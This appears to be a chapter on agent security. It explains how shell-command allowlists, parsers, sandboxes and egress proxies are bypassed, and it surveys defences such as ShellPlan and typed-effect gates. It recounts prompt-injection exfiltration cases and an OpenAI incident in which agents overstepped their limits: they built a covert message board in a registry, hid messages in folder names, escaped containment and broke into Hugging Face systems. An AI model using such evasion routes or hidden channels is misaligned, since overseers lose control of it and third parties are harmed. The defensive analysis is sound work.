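An agent that edits code on a developer's own computer can do a lot of damage without escaping a sandbox. Most coding agents therefore also check each shell command against an allowlist, and must ask before running most commands that aren't on it. Developers want the list to be broad, because people who are asked constantly soon approve almost everything. But an approved command can still do something the person who approved it meant to forbid. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the difficulties with permissions as "less about rules than about reading".

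### One command, read twice

In the usual design, the model writes a line of text and the harness parses it, working out where each command begins and ends and which words belong to it. The harness then checks the commands it found against its rules. If all of them are allowed, the harness passes the original line to a shell such as Bash, which parses the text again in its own way and runs it.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) calls this a parse-then-shell gate. The gate allows, asks about or denies a command string *s* based on *rules*(*parse*(*s*)), but the shell runs *s* itself. The earlier argument about *f* applies with the parser's output as the observation, so the rules can't distinguish a command that reads a file from one that overwrites it if both parse to the same output.

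Claude Code has a fairly careful version of this design. It splits a line at the symbols that join commands, and every part must pass before the line runs without a prompt. It removes certain wrappers, programs that only start another program (with a time limit, for example), and applies the rule for the inner program. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file separately. Rules that refuse a command take priority over rules that require a prompt, which take priority over rules that allow the command. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user.

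Even so, Anthropic warns that a rule to refuse a command or ask about it "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule covers the way the agent usually writes the command, but the agent can often start the same program in other ways. This weakness is very common in denylists (lists of forbidden commands). *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists from public projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to block.

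An allowlist entry can permit much more than the person who wrote it intended. An allowlist should still be safer than a denylist, because it blocks commands that nobody thought of.

### What the command text leaves out

Many programs that people think of as read-only, including some for viewing or searching files, have options that save output to a file or pass part of the work to another program. A rule that approves such a program by name also approves those options. Developers can write rules about arguments too, but Anthropic calls them fragile, partly because the same options can come in a different order. The shell also fills in variables and expands wildcards after the check, so the program may receive different arguments from the ones the harness checked.

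The text of a command that runs a script includes the script's name but not its contents. Claude Code's file rules apply to the agent's own file tools and to shell commands that it recognises as reading or writing files. They don't apply to a Python script that opens files itself, and Anthropic recommends the operating-system sandbox for that case. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model instead of the user reviews actions. This mode drops allow rules known to permit arbitrary code, such as blanket approval of an interpreter, though Anthropic describes this as a best effort.

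Another option is to read the script before running it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a classifier model to review some commands, and the classifier can open a script that a command would run. According to Cursor's *Run Modes* page, the classifier can wrongly allow or block a call. Reading ahead is practical for a short script but harder for a test suite, which may load hundreds of files and fetch others while it runs.

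The effect of a command also depends on its environment. Every process inherits environment variables, which are named settings, from whatever started it. They can determine which directories the shell searches for programs or which configuration a program loads, so the same command can behave differently in two shells. Claude Code prompts the user when a command changes certain sensitive variables. A change made by an earlier command is harder to account for, because the checker has to track it and determine how it affects each later command.

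This problem remains even if the gate doesn't have to interpret shell text. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that receives a structured description of each action, with the operation, objects and file locations already worked out. The gate made the expected decision in all 61 cases of a fixed test set, but Jing reports that, among other limits, it can't carry state from one statement to the next.

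### Shell built-ins and CVE-2026-22708

Shell built-ins are commands that the shell carries out itself. Some change the shell's own state, including the environment variables that later programs inherit.

In January 2026, a flaw of this kind in Cursor entered the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2026-22708. According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), certain shell built-ins could run without being on the allowlist and without the user's approval, and could change environment variables that influence commands the user trusted. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. The record rates its severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10, and CISA's assessment in the same record lists no known exploitation.

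A check based on program names misses this class of flaw because it examines which program is about to start, and a shell built-in runs without starting one. When an approved program starts later, its name and arguments are exactly what the user approved, so it passes the check too. The harm comes from the built-in and the program together, and the check never examines the combination. A monitor that records only new processes also misses the built-in, because the built-in doesn't create one.

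Checking shell built-ins too is a sensible fix, but it doesn't make an approved program's name a better guide to what the program will do. Someone still has to decide which environment changes are safe for every command that might follow.

Because of an earlier flaw, the allowlist check in Cursor versions before 1.3 could miss a command nested inside an approved one, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025). A better parser can fix that, because the nested command appears in the text. But in the built-in case, even a perfect parse of the approved command would show nothing unusual.

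In October 2025, before the second flaw became public, Cursor said on its *Agent Security* page that it did not consider the allowlist a security control and that bypasses might be possible. It now describes its run modes, including the allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Users who turn on an allowlist so they can leave the agent unattended are still likely to rely on it as a boundary.

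### A lexical model of a semantic problem

The largest public record of such failures comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects a language model to a user's shell, files, browser and messaging apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 security advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and 77 of them concerned the component that decides which commands may run.

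They looked closely at three of the 77, which OpenClaw's developers fixed as separate bugs within a few days in February. In the first, the checker and the shell split the same text into words differently. In the second, some programs bundled many tools and selected one at startup, so approving the bundle by name approved every tool in it. In the third, the checker looked for the full name of a forbidden option, but the program also accepted a shortened form.

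Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three bugs to the assumption that a checker can tell what a command is from its text alone, a root cause they call "Lexical Model vs. Semantic Reality". The allowlist compared strings, but the boundary it was supposed to enforce depends on how the shell interprets the string, which program ends up running and which options take effect. To fix the second bug, the developers had to write a new module because the existing code could not represent a program that turns into another one. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as the clearest sign that the original design assumed a fixed set of ways to run a program.

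A less popular agent with the same design as OpenClaw might have far fewer advisories simply because fewer people have looked. OpenClaw became extremely popular within weeks and attracted many security researchers, and 73 of the 470 advisories came from one coordinated audit. The repeated bypasses are still informative, since researchers kept finding new ways around the check after the developers had closed earlier ones.

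Suwansathit and colleagues propose that the checker work out how the shell will interpret each command, or that the harness run approved programs directly, without a shell. They consider a longer denylist the wrong remedy. Either proposal would help with the three bugs, but "semantic" here refers only to what the command will do on the machine, so neither would let the checker determine whose address is on the quarterly report.

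### How ParseGap tests a gate

Individual advisories don't show how common the problem is across products. Li found 171 public advisories about bypassing shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenClaw accounts for 113, and the other 58 are spread over ten mainstream coding agents. Li then built ParseGap to test the November 2026 versions of eight coding agents that people use. All eight pass approved text to a system shell.

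For each test, ParseGap gives one command string to the product's own checker, unmodified, and records the decision. Separately, it restores the project directory to its original state and runs the string in Bash inside an isolated Linux container with no network connection. Monitors record every program that starts and every lasting change to files in the project or to selected locations outside it. Li counts a violation if the checker allowed the string and the recorded effects break a reference policy.

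The main reference policy is read-only. It allows only listed programs for inspecting files and forbids any lasting change to a file. Li kept only the attack strings that had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them, so broken attacks did not affect a checker's score. The results cover unwanted changes and unwanted programs, but not leaks of confidential data.

Li sorts the violations by three boundaries at which the approved command and the executed one can come apart:

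- **Parse:** the checker and Bash disagree about where a command ends or which words it contains, and the string passes because of that disagreement.
- **Utility:** they agree about the commands, but the forbidden effect comes from a program's arguments, from environment variables set on the same line, or from output redirected to a file.
- **Confinement:** the command has a forbidden effect in the environment where the gate runs it, although the sandbox mode that the user configured would have prevented that effect.

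A violation can involve more than one boundary. Li found 17 separate root causes across the eight products. Seven were differences in parsing, and five were gaps in handling arguments, environment variables or redirected output. Two were defects in confinement or a classifier, and one was a rule that wrongly overrode another. The last two were permissive default settings for running without a user present, which Li lists separately from the defects.

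When an allowlist approves utilities by name, a command can do something forbidden even though every part of the system behaves as its developers specified. The checker finds an approved program name, the shell runs the text it received, and the program does what its manual describes, but together these steps produce the violation.

### What the eight checkers allowed

The table gives the lowest and highest share of forbidden cases that any of the eight checkers allowed under the read-only policy.

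| Test set | Cases | Lowest | Highest |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Attacks from published advisories | 33 | 6% | 64% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 1% | 56% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 1% | 46% |
| Machine-generated variations | 2,685 | 4% | 49% |
| Arguments of approved programs | 55 | 16% | 85% |
| Changes to files in the project | 28 | 14% | 96% |

Li selected these commands because they do something forbidden, so the rates don't estimate how often a checker errs in daily use. They are more useful for comparing kinds of failure. Five of the eight checkers allowed at most 4% of the syntax cases, which suggests that careful parsing works quite well. But four of those five allowed between 36% and 75% of the cases that relied only on the arguments of approved programs. No checker did well on those 55 cases. The best allowed 9 and the worst allowed 47.

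A more accurate parser probably wouldn't close this gap, because the checker had already parsed these commands correctly. Li found the same limit while building ShellPlan, a replacement gate. An early prototype, which had no rules for the arguments of individual programs, allowed 32 of the 55 cases.

Stricter checkers also interrupt users more often over harmless commands. Li tested the checkers on 161 harmless read-only commands and 316 commands that were not read-only. The two strictest each let through only 2 of the 316, but they asked the user about 17% and 23% of the harmless ones. Among products that Li could configure with the same policy, those that asked about fewer than 4% of the harmless commands let through between 12 and 53 of the 316. A developer who chooses a checker that asks less often therefore accepts more mistakes, though one that asks more often depends on a user who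 still reads the questions.

### From a wrong decision to a changed file

A checker's mistake matters only if an agent can turn it into a real effect. To test this, Li connected each of the eight agents to two frontier models and prompted the models to run chosen commands. The targeted effects occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model. In 14 of these, the agent's restrictions should have prevented the effects, and the other two involved a permissive default. All 56 control trials had the expected result, which confirmed that the products' checks were switched on.

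One model produced the effect in 45 of 46 trials and the other in 34 of 46. In 9 of the 12 trials where the second model didn't produce it, the model never tried to use the shell, so its own behavior prevented the effect more often than the product's gate did.

The prompts asked directly for particular commands, so the trials show that these effects are possible in the complete product. They don't measure how often an agent would write such a command during ordinary work, or how often an attacker could persuade it to. In a smaller experiment that more closely resembled an attack, Li put the instruction in a project file that two of the agents read, and 12 of 18 attempts had the targeted effect. Li again chose the commands beforehand, so an attacker who had to discover them would probably succeed less often.

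Li privately reported the newly found defects to the affected developers on 22 November 2026, giving them the usual 90 days to fix the defects before full details appear.

### When approval also removes the sandbox

A mistake by the checker would matter much less if a sandbox still confined the command. When Li tested one product's sandbox alone, it prevented lasting file changes in all 55 of the argument cases. But in that product, an approval rule also switched off the sandbox for the commands it matched, so one misreading of the text disabled two defences that had appeared to be separate.

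A product can also link approval and confinement by design. Cursor, which was not among the eight products, is an example. In May 2026, the *Terminal* page of its documentation stated that allowlisted commands "skip sandbox restrictions and run immediately". Cursor now recommends a mode in which allowlisted calls run immediately and other shell commands run in the sandbox when possible.

Some legitimate commands fail in a sandbox because they need a network connection or have to write outside the project. When one failed, Cursor offered the user options that included running it without restrictions and adding it to the allowlist. The user would be thinking of that one command, but the allowlist entry would give the same access to later commands that matched it. The Tymshare compiler's extra permission caused trouble in the same way.

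Li recommends keeping the two decisions separate, so that approving a command never loosens its sandbox. The read-only results support this, but most coding tasks require the agent to change files. When the agent was allowed to write to the project, the same sandbox protected the version-control data in 8 test cases and, as intended, allowed changes to ordinary project files in the other 20.

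## Can the command that was checked be made the command that runs?

The checkers in the last section fail partly because the harness reads a command and the shell then reads it again. One remedy is to keep both readings and make them agree. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* states that this requires a rule that a command may run without approval only if the checker reads every character exactly as every supported shell would. The paper marks the rule as unsolved because the author's own harness doesn't meet it. Li instead built ShellPlan, a replacement gate that removes the second reading. It reads the command once and runs what it read, without a shell.

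### How ShellPlan works

ShellPlan first compiles the text into a plan that lists each program to start, its arguments, any environment variables set on the same line, any files for input or output, and how the programs connect. It supports only part of Bash, including pipes, sequences, variables, wildcards and nested commands. If the text contains anything else, ShellPlan escalates, meaning it asks the user instead of guessing.

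Next, ShellPlan checks the plan against the policy and against a specification for each program, which lists the options and the number of arguments the program may receive. This step is meant to stop arguments from making an approved program write a file or start another program. Like an allowlist, a specification blocks anything it doesn't list, so if a harmless option is left out, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question. The specifications cover 20 common utilities, including six read-only subcommands of Git, the version-control program. A repository's settings can make Git run other programs, so ShellPlan checks those settings before each Git command.

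If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts each program directly with execve, the system call that runs a program with a given list of arguments. This avoids the parsing failures because no shell parses the command again after the check. ShellPlan may still interpret a command differently from Bash, which may give the agent a wrong result, but it runs only the version that the policy approved.

Finally, ShellPlan never loosens the operating-system sandbox when it approves a command. This addresses the failure in which an allow rule also switched off confinement. If the policy permits writing to the project, ShellPlan checks each output file again when opening it, to guard against the same race between check and use that affected Janus.

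### One harmless command

Suppose an agent wants to know how many lines in a project's Python files contain the word "TODO". It proposes `grep -h TODO *.py | wc -l`, in which grep finds the lines and wc counts them. Under a read-only policy that allows both programs, ShellPlan does the following:

1. It compiles the text into two commands joined by a pipe. The first has the program grep, an option, a search word and a wildcard. The second has the program wc and one option.
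2. It checks both commands against the policy and the specifications, and finds that neither sends output to a file.
3. It replaces the wildcard with the matching file names and checks grep's arguments again, since a file name that begins with a dash could act as an option.
4. It makes sure that both programs are installed outside the project, so that a file in the project can't pose as grep. Then it starts them with exactly those arguments and connects the output of one to the input of the other.

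If the agent had put `cd` before the command, ShellPlan would have escalated the whole line, because the subset of Bash it supports doesn't include `cd`.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about this design. The first, single interpretation, guarantees that if ShellPlan rejects a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its output files, although it may run a few fixed read-only checks of its own. If it admits the command, every process it starts directly is either a program in the approved plan or one of those checks, and no part of the original text goes to a shell.

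The second theorem, effect containment, limits what an admitted plan can do, provided that every program in it has a specification. The only processes that start are the plan's programs, ShellPlan's own checks, and helpers that trusted settings call for. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files that change are permitted output files, temporary files from sorting, and an index that Git refreshes.

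Effect containment depends on two assumptions. The first is that the inherited environment, settings outside the project, and installed programs are trustworthy, so an attacker controls only files in the project and text that the agent reads. The second is that each program follows its specification and interprets its options the same way ShellPlan does.

A proof about ShellPlan cannot establish how other people's programs behave, so Li tested the second assumption. An earlier round found nine mismatches between ShellPlan and the programs on whether an option takes the next word as its value. In the later round, ShellPlan matched the programs on all 1,213 options. None of the 85 permitted Git settings made Git start an outside program in 765 runs. These results hold for the versions Li tested, but an update to any of the programs could change them.

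The code also has to match the design. Li audited the code in three rounds and found 14 security flaws in the first two. In the third, Li found no flaws under read-only policies, but found a gap in the protection of version-control data when the policy permits writing.

### Tests against attacks and ordinary work

ShellPlan let through none of the 4,174 attack cases in the six test sets described earlier. An early prototype had failed on some of them, so Li could fix those failures before the final test. ShellPlan prompted for approval of 12 of the 161 harmless read-only commands (7%), while the two strictest existing checkers did so more than twice as often. It let through none of the 316 other commands.

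Li then gave ten models 19 tasks each under four defences. Nine tasks contained attacks and ten were harmless.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| An existing agent's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | About 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

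Zero successes in 90 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Agents completed the fewest harmless tasks under ShellPlan, partly because of how Li set up the test. Nobody was there to approve escalated commands, so the agents had to find another way. In four of the ten harmless tasks, Li also deliberately requested shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. On those, agents completed 25 of 40 runs under ShellPlan and 37 under the judge. On the other six, which were ordinary development work, they completed 49 of 60 under ShellPlan, 50 under the judge and 53 with no defence.

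ShellPlan's effect on harmless tasks also depends heavily on the model. With it, the six frontier models completed 56 of 60 such tasks. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 of 40 without a gate. An agent that runs into an escalation has to rewrite its command or use a different tool, and the smaller models managed this much less often. With a strong model, ShellPlan looks better than the judge because it is thousands of times faster and stopped the last six attacks.

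### Where command checking ends

ShellPlan showed a more basic limit when tested on recordings of real agents. It admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in 48 recordings of agents fixing software bugs, but none of 108 in 12 recordings from a different agent, because that agent began every command by changing directory. Li suggests that the compiler could track the directory, which seems a fairly ordinary engineering job.

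Test runners and interpreters are harder because a specification can restrict their options but not the project code they execute. ShellPlan escalates interpreters, and Li leaves test runners and build tools outside the containment theorem even when a policy permits them. When Li permitted pytest, a common Python test runner, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects that the policy forbade, even though ShellPlan ran each exactly as approved. All 44 were test runs.

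Most developers will permit tests anyway, because a coding agent that can't run them is much less useful. Checking the command more carefully doesn't help here, because the forbidden effect comes from files the command only names.

The same applies to the quarterly report, because the recipient's address is in the draft, not the command. ShellPlan, like ParseGap, doesn't cover leaks of confidential data anyway.

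### Approving typed effects

Some researchers now check typed effects instead of command text. A typed effect is a structured record of the kind of action the agent requests and the resource it would affect.

The gate that Jing tested uses such records to decide whether to approve an action. When it approves one, it issues a single-use credential tied to the exact operation, files, arguments and content, so a request that changes after approval fails. Jing ran 65 scripts, of which 25 had forbidden effects without the gate. With the gate, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. When Jing enforced the same policy with AppArmor instead, 8 of the 25 effects remained, because a rule that lets a program write to an area can't also stop it from destroying that area. But Jing's records describe only files, so the gate can't judge network requests.

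*Agenra* (2026) extends the idea to other resources. Each tool declares its effects. For example, an email tool declares that it sends a message to the address in its recipient argument, and the monitor checks the actual address. The user's permissions and a separate limit set for the application must both cover every effect. This distinguishes the accountant from the stranger if the user's permissions name the accountant's address. It also relies on the declaration being complete, but the patch-checking tool that Joos and Pradel built did far more than its description suggested.

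Checking a rule about the order of actions takes more than one record. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language in which a function's type lists the effects it may request. The compiler can then require, for example, that a request for approval comes before any request to write, even if the write happens in another part of the program. ETAS gave the expected result in every test, but there were only 10 scenarios and 6 small programs. Its proofs assume complete mediation.

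### LACUNA: type-checking the agent's own code

Agents often need to combine several steps, and a program is a natural way to do that. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent action as a gap in a program written in Scala, a language with strict types. The programmer states the task and the type of result that belongs in the gap. When the running program reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code against the variables and tools available at that point. If the check fails, none of the code runs, and the model gets the compiler's errors and tries again.

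In one example, a program holds a balance of 100 and prompts the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. An ordinary Python program could change the balance before reaching the mistake. LACUNA rejects all of the model's code, so the balance stays at 100.

The types can also limit what the code can access. Code needs a capability, in Hardy's sense of a reference that carries permission, to use a file or the network. The compiler tracks where each capability can go, so code that receives one for a single step can't store it for later. Scala still has features that bypass these checks, such as starting an outside program, so Zhao and colleagues recommend a "safe mode" that forbids them.

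The compiler rejected 8.6% of the fragments that one model wrote for a set of research questions. On 392 customer-service tasks, the same model completed 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a considerable loss of 14 percentage points, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". In prompt-injection tests across two models, 8 of 1,898 attempts succeeded. An attacker can still get the model to misuse a capability that the task needs, and Zhao and colleagues warn that "Well-typed is not correct". A fragment that emails the stranger has the same type as one that emails the accountant, unless the programmer gives the model a capability that can email only the accountant.

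In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use the language Haskell in a similar way. They argue that policies should not be written as rules about command strings, because users care about files and other resources. To test the worst case, they forced parts of the agent to obey every injected instruction. With policies on, the system resisted all 735 attacks for each of four models, but completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks, compared with 494 to 558 with policies off.

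Developers can add this kind of check to an existing agent without rewriting it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a compiler that agents can call as a tool through the Model Context Protocol. But the agent then has to write Scala, and the check helps little if the agent also keeps an ordinary shell.

### Judging what a command does as it runs

For test runners and other programs whose behavior nobody can specify in advance, a monitor can let the program run and check its effects. *Tether* (2026) infers an agent's actions from its system calls and checks them against rules that take earlier actions into account. In the runs it could model on two coding benchmarks, it caught every violation, with false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases.

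Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLOWSH* that the effects of shell commands depend too much on context to predict reliably. Their shell runs each command in a sandbox and keeps its file changes in a separate layer. When the command finishes, FLOWSH applies the changes if the policy permits them, and otherwise asks the user to accept or discard them together. A test suite can therefore run before the user decides whether to keep the changes it made. But nobody can take back data once another server has it, so FLOWSH has to decide on each network request before it is sent.

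## How does data leave through a network connection that is allowed?

Many agent sandboxes rely on a proxy with an egress allowlist to separate harmful network requests from useful ones. The proxy can stop an agent from sending files to an unknown server, but it helps much less if the server is on the list. Popular entries such as code-hosting sites accept uploads from anyone with an account.

### What a proxy can read

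A basic firewall filters traffic by IP address and port. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on Kubernetes, calls this insufficient because the addresses of outside services change, and recommends rules based on domain names. But a proxy that filters by domain name, like Claude Code's built-in one, can't read the request unless it decrypts the connection.

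In October 2025, Anthropic warned Claude Code users that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. Another possible way around the network filter that Anthropic lists is domain fronting, in which the host name visible to the proxy differs from the one inside the encrypted request.

Docker gives a similar warning about its own sandboxes for agents, which run in small virtual machines and send all their outside traffic through a proxy. According to Docker's *Policies* page, the ready-made "Balanced" policy allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries, while "Locked Down" requires the developer to list every destination. "Balanced" is a reasonable choice for coding because agents constantly need to install software. But even before the developer adds any rules, it lets an agent reach sites where strangers have accounts.

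A proxy that decrypts traffic can read the whole request, including whether it is a download or an upload, which part of the service it uses, which credential it carries and what data it contains. But every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy handles all their passwords and tokens.

But some of the facts that matter aren't in the request. A credential identifies an account to the service that issued it, but the proxy usually can't tell from the credential alone who controls that account. The request also doesn't show whether the agent is following an instruction from the user or one on a web page.

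### An approved domain and someone else's account

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes what can happen when a proxy lacks these facts. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. By default, the only files it can reach on that computer are its settings and a folder the user selects. Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Anthropic's models and store files, so the egress allowlist included it.

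A third party reported that this entry let data out. In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic writes that the sandbox worked perfectly but the data was still exfiltrated.

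An agent that emails the quarterly report to a stranger is a confused deputy misusing the user's own account. In the Cowork case, by contrast, the agent read the files with the user's permission but uploaded them with the attacker's key. Anthropic's servers accepted the upload because the key was valid and account holders may upload files to their own accounts.

Each allowlist entry gives the agent every function reachable at that domain. For this reason, Anthropic now suggests thinking of an entry as a "capability grant", though it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. An entry for a code host, for example, may let an agent create a public project as well as read one. If the service adds a feature, the agent can also gain access to it without anyone editing the list.

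Sandboxing can't fully isolate a successful prompt injection if an approved domain accepts uploads to an attacker's account. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, therefore made too strong a claim when it stated that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

### Why the fix is inside the virtual machine

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy, which decrypts the virtual machine's traffic to the API. The virtual machine receives its own token when a Cowork session starts, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, which closes an indirect route out.

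The proxy only has to check whether the credential in the request is the one Anthropic issued to this session, which is a simple string comparison. It doesn't have to judge the files or detect the hidden instructions.

But that comparison requires knowing where the request came from. At Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program that uses the API, and many of those programs legitimately use other keys. The one token this session should use is known at the virtual machine, so Anthropic put the check there.

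This reasoning rules out a check on the servers, but a proxy on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine, could presumably make the same comparison. It might also be harder to tamper with than a proxy inside the virtual machine, which an agent with root access there could probably interfere with. Anthropic notes that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained such access, because the other four depend on the guest's kernel.

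The fix also works for only one service. Other domains on an allowlist need their own checks, and some may not offer a separate token for each session. A session token wouldn't protect the quarterly report either, because the agent would email the report to the stranger from the user's own mailbox with the user's credential.

Anthropic describes a February 2026 security exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the leak, because the user had entered the instructions. An allowlist that blocked unknown destinations would have stopped it, as would keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

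Filtering by host is worthwhile, but it fails when an attacker can receive data at a host the agent needs. Such leaks are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that after a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call".

### Leaks before the connection

Data can also leave before a program connects to anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a diagnostic command that Claude Code could run without asking for permission. The command caused DNS lookups that could carry data off the developer's machine.

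Before connecting to a host by name, a program normally queries DNS, the system that translates names into numeric addresses. The query may travel to servers outside the local network, so it is an outgoing message even if no connection follows. A proxy that handles only web traffic never receives it. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of least privilege, since the agent could give the command any arguments, and to a lack of control over where sensitive information flows.

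Blocking DNS completely would break many programs. The rules in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* block all traffic by default, but they still let an agent reach the cluster's DNS service. That service therefore needs its own restrictions, such as answering only queries for approved names. Otherwise an agent could send data out in DNS queries, even with a strict allowlist for web connections.

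### A registry that became a message board

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved an internal service that OpenAI had allowed so its agents could install software. OpenAI's technical report explains that its models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents ran in containers without direct internet access. The service was an internal copy of Artifactory, a package registry made by JFrog. It served as a mirror, a local source of public packages, so the containers didn't have to contact public registries themselves.

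OpenAI gave many containers the same credential for the registry, and agents could use it to store files as well as download them. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the registry asking others to upload the file. Agents in other runs found such notes and began to leave their own, and the registry gradually became a message board.

OpenAI stresses that the agents built this message board without exploiting a vulnerability. They used a credential they had been given, on a service they were supposed to reach. The containers were separate, but all of them could read from and write to the same registry. Early Linux monitors had the same problem with pairs of confined processes that passed data to each other while each obeyed its own policy. A network monitor would have recorded containers exchanging data with their package registry, as they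 did whenever they installed software.

In May and again in July, agents found vulnerabilities in Artifactory, the registry, that let them reach outside sites through it. On 9 July, an agent that already had root access to its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory. The rule against direct connections had worked, but the containers could still reach the registry, which could connect to places they could not.

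These two uses of the registry needed different fixes. JFrog fixed the vulnerabilities, and its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) directs customers to Artifactory 7.161. But anyone with permission to write to a patched registry could still have used it as a message board. JFrog acknowledges that the agents had used a leftover upload credential as shared memory. The message board also made the vulnerabilities more dangerous, because agents used it to share what they had discovered.

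On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the registry to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Heavy use by agents crashed the registry on 4 July, and OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. By 8 July, agents were communicating again by putting messages in folder names, where a scan of the files' contents would not have found them.

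The agents were looking for answers to their test questions and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and it announced this the next day. It reports no effect on its own customers' data.

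### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off all outbound network access from these research workloads, at least initially. It blocked their access to the Artifactory registry and later removed the registry from that environment. Under the new design, technical controls prevent high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. Workflows that need web pages can use a service that supplies cached copies. Lower-risk workloads can be given permission, case by case, to have this service fetch live pages.

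OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed the network so that one compromised workload or service doesn't by itself open a path to the internet. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nearly a month after the incident, many training and evaluation jobs for its next model were still on hold.

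On 20 September, another model reached the web. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured DNS server and reports that OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the opening as a gap in DNS filtering. As in the Claude Code case, DNS lookups were a weak point in an environment that otherwise restricted connections.

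OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training. According to Kitson, the most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training, though OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. OpenAI also told its strongest models to try to break the new boundaries. Some communicated between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing, a channel that no list of network destinations covers.

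### What each remedy can distinguish

Developers can narrow an allowed connection in several ways, and each has a cost in useful work.

| Remedy | What it can distinguish | Work it prevents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Allowlist of hosts | Approved hosts from all others | Tasks that need an unlisted site |
| Proxy that decrypts and limits requests | Downloads from uploads, and one function of a service from another | Tasks that need a blocked function, and programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
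| Credential bound to the session | The session's own account from an attacker's | Legitimate use of a second account |
| Read-only mirror | Fetching a package from publishing one | Uploads, and use of packages the mirror doesn't hold |
| No live internet | No outside requests get through, so there is nothing to distinguish | Tasks that need current information or an effect on the outside world |

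A read-only mirror would have prevented the first version of OpenAI's message board, because agents couldn't have stored notes in it. But information can still leave through a read-only mirror, because a request to read something also contains text. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes hid messages in web addresses. If a mirror fetches missing packages from a public registry on demand, it also sends the names of those packages to the registry. A complete copy made in advance avoids this, but an agent that needs a new package has to wait for someone to add it.

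Removing live internet access is the strongest of these protections, and it suits training and testing because those tasks rarely need to change anything outside the sandbox. It's much less practical for an office assistant, because it would also block legitimate messages, such as an email to the accountant. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests a compromise in which sandboxes have no outside access by default. When a task needs access, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person has to approve it. That person can supply the missing fact of whether the task calls for the request, but only if they read the prompt. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts.

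None of the remedies in the table can allow the email to the accountant and block the one to the stranger unless someone writes a rule about recipients. Pirch and colleagues recommend such rules, including limits on which accounts an agent may contact in a messaging app, but in May 2026 they found that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

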